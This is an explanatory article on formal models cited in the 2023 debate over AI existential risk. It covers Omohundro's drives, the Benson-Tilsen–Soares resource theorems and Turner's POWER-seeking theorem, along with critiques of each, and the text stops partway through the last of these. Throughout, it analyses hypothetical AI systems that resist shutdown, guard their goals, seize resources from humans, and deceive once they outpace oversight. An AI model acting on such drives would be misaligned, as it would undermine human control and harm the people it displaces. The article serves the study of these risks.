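# Formal results cited as partial models of AI catastrophe in the 2023 debate

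## The 2023 demand for a model and the results offered in reply

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. The case for that view is mostly verbal, but a few formal or half-formal results cover parts of it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking AI would develop certain "drives", such as a drive to keep running. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in a simplified kind of environment, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a model in 2020 in which a machine that optimizes an incomplete version of what people want ruins whatever that version leaves out. None of these works describes a catastrophe from start to finish.

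In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. As best he could tell, after twenty years or so of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". He was speaking to the host Russ Roberts in episode 893 of the podcast EconTalk, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), released on May 15. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces the key passages. Cowen wanted explicit assumptions and something to test, as with COVID and climate change, where a doubter can open a model, dislike its assumptions and then see how it does against data. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also shared the show's summary of his position, which adds the political complaint that people worried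 about AI are too ready to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain.

Cowen had made a narrower version of the request in April, on his blog Marginal Revolution. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had written a paper arguing that natural selection would favor AIs over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen replied that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models of selection, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one. He wanted the model to include two assumptions. The first was that people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection will push AIs toward pleasing people, at least for a while. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer pays for results when effort is hard to observe. Cowen noted that such a contract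 may get the best possible result from a risk-neutral AI, while a risk-averse AI will shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. He complained that neither assumption plays much of a role in Hendrycks's paper.

### The terms

The results and several of the replies to Cowen rely on a few terms from economics and computer science, all of which can be illustrated with the example of one robot.

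A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A robot whose utility function gives 1 to "the coffee arrives" and 0 to everything else prefers any future with coffee to any future without it. When outcomes are uncertain, an expected-utility maximizer weights each number by its probability and chooses the plan with the highest total. This robot would therefore choose a plan with a 90% chance of coffee over one with an 80% chance, regardless of the plans' other effects.

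A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of states, actions and transitions in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Suppose the robot can be at its dock, in a corridor, in the kitchen or switched off. The corridor joins the dock and the kitchen, and has an off switch in it. Once the robot is off, it stays off.

A *reward function* gives every state of such a model a number, and the robot's behavior earns its score from those numbers. One reward function gives 1 for every moment in the kitchen and 0 for every moment elsewhere. (Utility rates a whole outcome, while reward accumulates state by state. Writers on AI risk often slide between the two.)

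A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. One example is to go from the dock to the corridor, go from the corridor to the kitchen, and stay in the kitchen. An *optimal policy* earns the most reward possible under a given reward function, and this one is optimal when the reward is in the kitchen.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, so many different agents would pursue them. If the robot's reward is moved from the kitchen to the dock or the corridor, the optimal policy heads for a different place but still never touches the off switch. Only a reward on the "off" state would send the robot there. The example does not assume that the robot fears death or wants to live. The claim is about which actions score best, not whether a real machine would find or take them.

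### What people answered

On LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, some readers pointed out in June 2023 that models did exist, listing Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's forecasts of AI development, David Roodman's work on explosive growth and Robin Hanson's older models of automation. This quickly drew the obvious objection that those models end with AI transforming the economy, while Cowen was asking about the part where people die. For that part, one participant offered what he called a simple game theory model, in which an expected-utility maximizer with mature technology and a misaligned utility function kills you.

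That model takes a couple of lines to write out. Let R be all the resources within the system's reach and h the portion that people need to stay alive. Suppose that the system's utility u rises with resources and gives no weight to people, and that "mature technology" means nobody can stop the system from taking h or penalize it for doing so. Then u(R) > u(R − h), and the maximizer takes everything. The inequality is trivial, and small changes reverse the conclusion. If the utility function adds a bonus w for human survival, the system spares people whenever w is larger than u(R) − u(R − h). If seizing h uses up c in resources, the system compares u(R − c) with u(R − h) and leaves people alone when c is larger than h. The original conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the machine is a maximizer, that it gives people no weight and that resistance takes nothing from it,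 and the model contains no argument for any of the three.

Other answers appeared in replies to the challenge itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed to Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI, which breaks the case for catastrophe into a series of premises, but predicted that Cowen would not like it. The commenter also objected that Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that every premise has to hold for the conclusion to follow, which seemed a poor fit for a danger that might arise in several ways. Another commenter thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a pretense of knowledge, because nobody knows which technical path leads to general AI or what preferences such a system would start with. A third had built a small simulation in which alignment first improves, then falls fast once the AI's skill at deception exceeds human capacity for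 oversight. By that commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but no actual evidence. There was also a prediction market on whether he would publicly accept any model as an actual one by October 15, 2023.

The LessWrong copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* drew the sharpest objection to the demand. Imagine someone ten million years ago, one commenter wrote, who suspects that the descendants of chimpanzees may threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two live on different continents, a sloth would win a fight, and no trend line of sloth deaths exists to extrapolate. The suspicion can only take the form of a speculative story about things like weapons, and the story would have been right. (It would also be easy to tell such stories about threats that never came, which is presumably part of why Cowen wanted more than a story.)

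Another commenter took the request at face value and offered $300 for a model of one link in the chain, the relation between the resources an AI invests in improving itself and the capability it gains. In the computer game Factorio, miners dig up the material for more miners, so their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore. An optimizing compiler that improves itself on every pass is also a self-improver, but it doesn't take over anything. The two cases differ in the shape of the curve that relates investment to capability. The commenter also suggested checking that the model does not imply that a self-improving program would have destroyed humanity in 1982.

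Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* was a reply to an earlier post of Cowen's rather than to the interview. Aschenbrenner offered an analogy with the command and control of nuclear weapons and explicitly declined to build a long chain of argument, since Cowen had made fun of "nine-part arguments". In a footnote he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years and linked to further reading, including Carlsmith's report and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, a later version of which relies on Turner's theorem.

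That footnote is the closest any of these replies comes to the three results. No known direct reply to Cowen names Omohundro's drives, Turner's theorem or the incomplete-proxy model. The results belong to the 2023 debate because people were citing them elsewhere, for their own purposes, while Cowen was saying he could not find a model.

### Who cited the results, and for what

Two months before the interview, Turner's theorem had already appeared in a prominent safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with GPT-4 in March 2023. The report states that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents". The first half of that statement closely follows the wording of Turner and colleagues' conclusion. OpenAI used it to explain why it wanted to test its model for power-seeking behavior. This was a modest use, because a result about optimal policies can justify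 looking for a behavior without showing that GPT-4 has it.

The paper that Aschenbrenner linked to, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), gives the theorem a larger role. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann set out to restate the argument for AI risk in terms of how developers train large models. They take the informal thesis of instrumental convergence from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and illustrate it with Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They add that survival helps a coffee-fetching machine only until the coffee arrives, so the worrying cases are long-term goals. People tend to omit this qualification when they repeat the line. The paper then presents Turner's theorem as "a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis" and mentions two later papers that extend the result beyond optimal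 policies, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) and one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar.

The sentence about a formal statement may be somewhat later than the quarrel with Cowen, because it appears in a version of Ngo and colleagues' paper that cites work from 2024. Ngo and colleagues were circulating a revision in September 2023, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2024.

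The same version cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy model for a separate claim, that exploiting even small loopholes may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. An AI might learn a goal such as honesty in a form slightly different from the human one, and strong optimization toward some other goal, such as making money, would then exploit the difference. Ngo and colleagues also briefly defend arguing before the formal work exists. They write that neural networks are close to black boxes, so nobody can formally verify what a network will do, that new behaviors can appear with little warning, and that the field moves fast. They were not addressing Cowen, but theirs is the most considered answer to his complaint in any of these documents, and in it they concede that much of the case had not yet reached the stage he was asking for.

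In October 2023, Rose Hadshar used stronger language than Ngo's "formal statement". She wrote in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that there are "formal proofs" that instrumental convergence holds for various kinds of AI systems, and gave Turner's theorem and both of its extensions as examples. A formal statement fixes what the thesis means in one setting, but saying that the thesis has been proved for kinds of AI systems suggests that the setting resembles those systems, which critics dispute. Hadshar also listed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among theoretical demonstrations of specification gaming, meaning behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its point, and noted that these demonstrations depend on model assumptions. The philosopher David Thorstad stays closer to Ngo's wording in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, where he describes the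 theorems as attempts to "give formal articulation" to the idea and raises five challenges against them.

Of the works that cited the results that autumn, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the least use of them. This short consensus statement came from the most eminent group to cite the results, including two of the founders of deep learning. Turner's theorem is one of four references for its claim that future AI systems "could use undesirable strategies" as means to an end. Two of the others report experiments on language models, and the last is the Off-Switch Game, a small model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. The statement also cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as one of three references for the claim that more capable systems can better exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing. Their model fits that claim only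 loosely, since it concerns an objective that omits things people value, and no overseer in it is deceived. Omohundro is not among the statement's 65 references.

Yoshua Bengio, the first signatory, had also written two long posts on his blog that year. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* lays out the argument almost like a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. It argues that brains are machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine; that computers have advantages of speed, memory and copying, so such a machine would surpass people; and that we already know how to train systems toward goals, so a superintelligent system with goals of its own could be built, and it might do catastrophic harm unless those goals included human well-being. The post's argument for dangerous subgoals uses only words and examples, and its eight references include none of the three results.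 In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says that self-preservation may emerge as a "convergent instrumental goal", and warns that a measure that looked good may stop being good once someone optimizes for it. Turner's theorem deals with the first of these problems and the proxy model with the second, but the post names neither result.

Participants in the debate relied most on Turner's theorem, then on the proxy model, and very little on Omohundro's paper, the oldest of the three. The audience was probably part of the reason. Some safety researchers preferred to give their machine-learning colleagues a theorem from a leading conference, because it was a better reference for those readers than Omohundro's essay.

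### Which steps the results cover

A theorem about power-seeking supplies only part of a model of AI catastrophe. Hadshar, following Carlsmith, divides the argument for catastrophe into preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and consequences. The table below splits those into smaller steps and marks where each result applies.

| Step | What has to be true | Formal result that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
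| 1. Capability | Developers build a system that does many important tasks at or above human level | None |
| 2. Goal-directedness | The system pursues goals consistently over long periods | None proves it; the results start from some kind of decision-maker or optimizer |
| 3. Misalignment | The goals differ from what people want, because developers specified them badly or because training instilled the wrong ones | The proxy model, for badly specified objectives only |
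| 4. Power-seeking | The system tries to gain resources and options and to avoid shutdown | Omohundro's drives, argued mostly in words; the theorem of Turner and colleagues; its extension by Turner and Tadepalli |
| 5. Success | The attempt works against people who resist it | None |
| 6. Permanence | People lose control for good, and the loss is a catastrophe | None |

Each of these results could be called a *partial model*, a formal result that covers one step of the argument for catastrophe and leaves the other steps to separate support. Climate science has many partial models, such as models of ice sheet melt that don't cover emissions, and their narrow scope isn't considered a flaw. But a partial model can change an overall estimate only by a limited amount, and Bengio gives a formula that shows the limit.

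His FAQ asks readers for four probabilities. P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and P_C is the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by leading it to develop subgoals of its own. P_D is the chance that existing defenses protect us anyway. The risk is then roughly

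P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two bad things happens, assuming they are independent. With invented values of 0.5 for P_A, 0.1 for P_B, 0.2 for P_C and 0.8 for P_D, the middle factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2, or just under 3%. If the power-seeking theorems persuaded a reader to raise P_C from 0.2 to 0.6, the risk would rise to 6.4%. Even if P_C were 1, the other two factors would limit the risk to 10%. The theorems have no bearing on a reader's disagreement with Bengio about how soon superhuman AI will arrive or how well defenses will hold.

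The proxy model fits the sequence less neatly than the table suggests. In this model, people lose what they value because the machine spends resources on the wrong things, and this can happen without the machine deceiving anyone, resisting shutdown or seizing power. The model can therefore support step 3 of the argument or describe a shorter route to a bad outcome that skips step 4. The results also do not automatically combine into a longer argument. Omohundro reasons about agents with utility functions, Turner about reward functions over the states of an MDP, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about measurable features of the world that compete for limited resources. Anyone using the proxy model and the power-seeking theorem together to argue for a loss of control would first have to show that the same system satisfies the assumptions of both.

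## Omohundro's basic AI drives and the first attempt to formalize them

The oldest of the three results is the least formal. In March 2008 Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence, using a chess robot as his example of an AI that sounds harmless. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless its designers were very careful. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he calls these behaviors "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He meant the claim to cover any sufficiently advanced system that picks the actions most likely to achieve a goal, whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

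"The Basic AI Drives" presents arguments about AI systems but proves no theorem about them. It relies on a theorem from economics about consistent preferences, which does not mention machines.

### The six drives

The argument for self-improvement is that a change to a system's own software lasts for the rest of its operation. Suppose a chess robot wins 100 games a month, and could stop playing for a month to rewrite its search algorithm, after which it would win 120. It would lose 100 wins during the rewrite and gain 20 a month afterwards, so it would make up the loss after five months of play. The argument requires that the system can alter itself, can predict the effects and has enough future left, and that the new version keeps the old goal. Omohundro saw that a rewrite that subtly changed the goal could spoil everything afterwards, and he concluded that such systems would study themselves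 closely before changing anything. But a system that could not verify its successor's goals might do better not to build one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disagrees with Omohundro about this drive. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system with a built-in aversion to editing its own code could write a second program to do the improved computation for it.

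Omohundro's case for rationality starts with a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If the traveler starts in Chicago and pays $1 for each move to a preferred city, he will return to Chicago $3 poorer. The expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, generalizes the example. In Omohundro's version, an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility is open to losses like this one. Markets and evolution select against only the weaknesses that some competitor already exploits. A self-improving AI, he argued, would look for every possible weakness in itself and fix those that were worth the resources required.

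That last step assumes that the benefits of consistency outweigh its drawbacks. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted this in *AI prediction case study 5*, part of a paper for a 2012 conference. They pointed out that people are inconsistent and buy extended warranties, yet most do not repeatedly lose money to the same trick. An agent that starts without a utility function also has a reason not to adopt one, because anything the function leaves out could be lost for good. They added that any sequence of decisions fits some utility function if the function may be complicated enough, so calling a system a utility maximizer is not enough to predict what it will do. Predictions also require the assumption that the function is fairly simple. Much depends on this assumption, because the other four drives all start from a maximizer.

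A system with a utility function uses it to rate every plan, including plans to replace that function. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist talks into burning books. That future is terrible by the agent's current utility function, so the agent guards the function against changes. The argument assumes that the function is about the world and not about the system's own contents. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. One is a strange function that rewards the system for storing a different function. Another arises when storage is scarce and the system can delete a part of its function that it expects never to use. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that a system might adopt a desire for revenge even at a loss to itself, and show it to rivals as a deterrent. Similarly, a system can deter blackmail by verifiably giving itself an enormous dislike of paying, since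 nobody would then gain by blackmailing it.

Counterfeit utility is a high score without the thing the score was supposed to measure. When researchers wired rats' pleasure centers to a lever, the rats pressed it and ignored food. Similarly, if a chess robot's utility function is "make my internal register of games won as big as possible", its best plan is to increase the register without playing chess. If the function refers to actual games, that plan earns no utility, and the robot has a reason to protect the register from corruption. The drive to prevent counterfeit utility therefore appears only if the designers manage to write the goal in terms of the world. Omohundro treated this as a matter of careful wording, which is plausible for chess but much less so for goals that nobody knows how to measure.

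Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave an argument for self-protection that he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. As with the coffee-fetching machine, the argument holds only if the goal extends past the moment of shutdown and shutdown would mean less chess. If the owners plan to replace the robot with a stronger player that has the same goal, switching off is the better plan. The system must also represent the off switch, but an ordinary chess program searches over board positions, which don't include one. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, makes roughly this complaint.

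The last drive is to acquire resources: space, time, matter and free energy. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, explains that most goals need physical and computational resources and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome. The argument assumes that extra resources keep helping, that they are worth more than what the agent gives up to get them, and that the utility function does not count harm to whoever had them before. Some goals don't meet these assumptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

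Armstrong and his coauthors separated a weak version of Omohundro's thesis, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong version, that it very likely would. They judged the weak version nearly certain and thought the strong one depended on assumptions like those above. They also offered humans as partial counterexamples, since many people avoid self-improvement or trade some mental sharpness for pleasure. One reader of *AI prediction case study 5* disagreed, arguing that people earn money in order to spend it, so spending it on a trip to Tahiti does not show that they had no use for it.

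### What Bostrom's restatement added

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) turned the list of drives into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. The means Bostrom listed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, which nobody feels toward filing a tax return even though doing so is useful for most people's goals.

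Bostrom also supplied a premise that Omohundro's argument needed, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. Without it, someone could accept every step of the argument about resources and still expect a very intelligent system to be benevolent.

Much of the rest of Bostrom's restatement consists of qualifications. He saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency, since an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having some. More intelligence is not always worth having either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Software that can duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so keeping its goals could matter more than survival. He thought the case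 for unlimited resource acquisition was strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and very cheap technology. Agents without that technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may gain too little from expansion to justify it.

Thorstad thinks the thesis still needs to defend its inference from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

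### A universe divided into regions

The first attempt to put any of this into mathematics came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) described the earlier arguments as "primarily philosophical" and proved a version of the claim about resources in a model they built.

Their universe has *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for every region at once. It also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. An action may use up those resources, return them, or return them with something extra. Anything the agent does not allocate carries over to the next step. A resource here can be energy or matter, but also a technology that makes new actions possible.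 When the agent stops, its utility is the sum

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest possible total.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its utility for that region is the same in every state. The authors call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if no action in it loses any of the resources put in and at least one action brings out new ones. They then prove three theorems:

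- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits alongside some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
- If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
- The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to it.

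The proof of the second theorem is short. Let u be the value of the best result the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region. If the region's resources allow a plan worth more than u, every strategy that takes nothing is worth less than that plan, so it cannot be optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

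The conclusion also establishes only that an optimal strategy must take something from the region, possibly very little. To show an agent taking nearly everything from a region, the paper uses a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X (disordered). Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit of energy. The agent maximizes the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells, or all but one.

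### Two regions and some changed assumptions

The simplest interesting case has two regions. The agent values only region 1, where each unit of resources is worth one point, and it starts with 10 units. Region 2 contains 5 units, and extracting them uses up 1 of the agent's units. The agent scores 10 if it leaves region 2 alone and 10 − 1 + 5 = 14 if it extracts the resources, so it extracts them. The calculation is the same even if people live in region 2 and need those 5 units.

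Suppose instead that the agent puts some value v on leaving region 2 as it is. Like the survival bonus in the simple game theory model, v stops the extraction if it is larger than the gain, which is 4 here. A designer could then prevent extraction by making v large enough, but leaving a region as it is is an unusual thing to value. In the Bit Universe the agent values 1s. If the people in a region like the pattern 1001, and no energy is available from elsewhere, an agent that cares about the region burns one of the 0s for the energy to flip the other. This leaves 1X11, which scores higher for the agent but is not the pattern the people like.

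If people can resist by making extraction use at least 4 more units of resources, the agent's gain disappears. If their resistance only makes success uncertain, the agent has to weigh the odds. Suppose it uses 1 unit to try, gains 5 with probability p, and loses a further 10 to retaliation if it fails. The expected gain is 5p − 1 − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 73%. Without retaliation, the threshold would be 20%. Shulman (2010) argued more generally, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, that an AI less sure of winning has less reason to start a conflict rather than cooperate. The theorems don't cover plans that can fail and lose resources, because such plans are not cheap lunches. They apply only if the agent can take the resources safely.

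When trade is possible, whether the agent trades or takes resources by force depends on its strength. Suppose resistance means that extraction uses 3 units, for a net gain of 2, while the people in region 2 will sell 4 units for 1, for a net gain of 3. The agent trades. If it later becomes strong enough to extract using only 1 unit again, force yields a net gain of 4 and it stops trading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this reasoning against J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who had argued that powerful AIs would behave ethically because cooperation would benefit them. In the model, the agent cooperates only while no other option yields more. Repeated trade can still be the better option, since two rounds yield 6, compared with 4 from a single seizure that ends the trading.

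The physicist Frank Tipler had offered another reason for optimism, that powerful systems would leave people alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. But if the example had a third region with 1,000 units, the agent would take those and still gain by taking the 4 from region 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that Earth is not a poor target, since a square meter of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in biomass. Their reply works against Tipler's argument as stated, but it depends on a model in which the agent acts everywhere at once and can take as many steps as it likes, so collecting a large resource never delays collecting a small one. A system with a deadline, or with only one probe to send, might well skip region 2.

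The agent must also have a use for more resources. If region 1 can absorb only 10 units, leaving region 2 alone is as good as stripping it. Bostrom doubted that modest goals offer much protection. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has 32, as long as checking has no relevant downside and the resources have no better use. Even a small downside would eventually stop it, since each check adds less than the one before.

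### Thorstad's objections and the best reply

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs. He asks what they add. That an agent indifferent to humanity will treat people badly is no discovery, he writes, and he compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. The theorem about agents who do care is more interesting to him, but it supports only the claim that a superintelligence will sometimes move resources out of the region where people live. Most decision-makers do that kind of thing, and often should. A catastrophe requires a transfer large enough to disempower humanity permanently, and nothing in the model makes such a transfer likely. (His restatement adds up utility over every time step, while the original counts only the final state, but the objections do not depend on the difference.)

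Thorstad also objects that the model's agent is intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet has preferences too crude to represent ordinary moral reasons against doing so. He calls this the "wise fool problem". Philosophers have long proposed ways to resist terrible tradeoffs, such as absolute constraints, extra weight for the worst off, risk aversion and limits on how much utility anything can provide. A sophisticated system could presumably use some of these.

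Someone has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and designers could put a large weight on the region where people live. Resources would then flow toward people instead of away from them. Thorstad also suggests other simple repairs. For example, the agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. In the two-region example, extraction scores 14 and leaving region 2 alone scores 10. If γ is 0.5 for extraction and 1 for leaving region 2 alone, the scores become 7 and 10, so the agent leaves it alone.

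The best reply starts from the fact that a larger weight does not change what the agent is trying to maximize. The people who wanted 1001 do not get it from an agent that puts more weight on 1s. A large weight on the human region protects people only if the designers have also correctly described what people want there, and the model shows clearly what goes wrong if they have not.

Some of the proposed repairs also fail to stop extraction on their own. Risk aversion makes no difference in the basic example, because nothing in it is uncertain. A limit on utility only shrinks the gain from extraction. Suppose x units in region 1 are worth 1 − 1/(1 + x), which can never exceed 1. Ten units are then worth about 0.909 and fourteen about 0.933, so the agent still extracts, for a gain of about 0.024. It would refrain if it placed even a slightly larger value on leaving region 2 alone. Thorstad's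 suggestion therefore helps only if the agent also has a little of this kind of concern.

The γ rule is harder to answer because it works in the example if the estimate is accurate, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave room for it. They conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximizers or give them goals that include what people want for their own region. The real disagreement is over whether developers will manage either, which the theorems do not address. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but they take this from other writers and do not prove it. Thorstad is right that the model gives no reason to think catastrophe likely. But the model is a good answer to Tipler, and to anyone who expects trade to protect people from a much stronger agent with no concern for them.

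The model also formalizes only part of Omohundro's list. It assumes a rational agent with a fixed utility function, so it cannot explain why a system would become rational or protect its goals, and the problem of counterfeit utility does not arise. The agent is not part of the universe it acts on, so self-preservation is awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which certain states of a region leave the agent with no effective actions from then on, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". Turner and colleagues' later theorem treats shutdown as one of the ordinary states the agent can reach.

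## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model takes resources because the model already contains them. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, used a model with no resources, only a set of states and the moves between them, and asked what the best policies for many different reward functions have in common. A heavily revised version, with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli as additional authors, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

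Turner explained that September on the podcast AXRP that the question came out of an earlier project. As a graduate student at Oregon State University, he had worked on agents penalized for actions that changed their ability to pursue randomly generated goals. In one test, the agent could reach its target by shoving a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer path around the box. The penalty favored the longer path, although the designers had not mentioned the box. Turner did not know why protecting the ability to pursue random goals should also protect things people care about, so he began working through small environments to find out.

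### Paths through a small environment

An example with five states is enough to show most of the theory. An agent at a starting state can enter "off", where it stays forever, or go on to a hub. From the hub it must move to A or B, where it stays forever.

The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%. An agent with γ close to 1 is farsighted.

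Each path through the environment has a *discounted visit distribution*, which gives each state a weight equal to the total discounted time the agent spends there. If the agent goes straight to "off" at γ = 0.9, the start has a weight of 1 and "off" has a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of 10. If it settles in A, the weights are 1 for the start, 0.9 for the hub and 8.1 for A, which also total 10.

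A path's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. If the start and the hub have no reward, "off" has 0.6, A has 0.9 and B has 0.3, then going to "off" is worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, settling in A is worth 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.29 and settling in B is worth 2.43, so the optimal policy goes to A. A different reward function would change these values but not the weights, which depend only on the environment and the discount rate. The theory can therefore compare states before anyone has chosen a goal.

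Some options never improve on the alternatives, whatever the agent's goal. If the agent could alternate between A and B forever, its long-run average reward would fall between the rewards for A and B, so alternating could never do better than staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and having them available in a state gives the agent no advantage.

### How POWER measures a state

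In the theorem, the power of a state is how well an optimal agent can do from there on average, across a distribution of reward functions. The authors write it in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. Let R(s) be the reward of state s, and let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the distribution.

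The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the present reward whatever it does next, so that reward does not reflect its control over the future. The weights of all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ corrects for this by turning the weighted sum of future rewards into an average reward per future step.

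Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At "off", every future step yields the reward of "off", which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. At the hub, every future step yields the larger of two draws, A's and B's. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the larger draw averages 2/3, and POWER at the hub is 2/3. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

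At the start, POWER depends on the discount rate. The largest of *n* uniform draws averages n/(n + 1). A very shortsighted agent in effect chooses between two next states, "off" and the hub, so its POWER is close to 2/3. A very farsighted agent in effect chooses among three places to end up, so its POWER is close to 3/4.

Waiting also reduces POWER. The 2019 paper compares a state that leads immediately to a choice of two end states with one that leads to a choice of three after a step of waiting. The immediate choice of two gives POWER of 2/3, while the delayed choice of three gives (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. The delayed choice therefore gives more POWER only when γ is above 2/3, meaning that the agent cares enough about the future.

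An action *seeks POWER*, compared with another action, if it leads on average to a state with more POWER. In the example, going on to the hub seeks POWER compared with switching off. Every optimal policy that goes to the hub then gives up some of that POWER on its next move, to A or B, where POWER is only 1/2.

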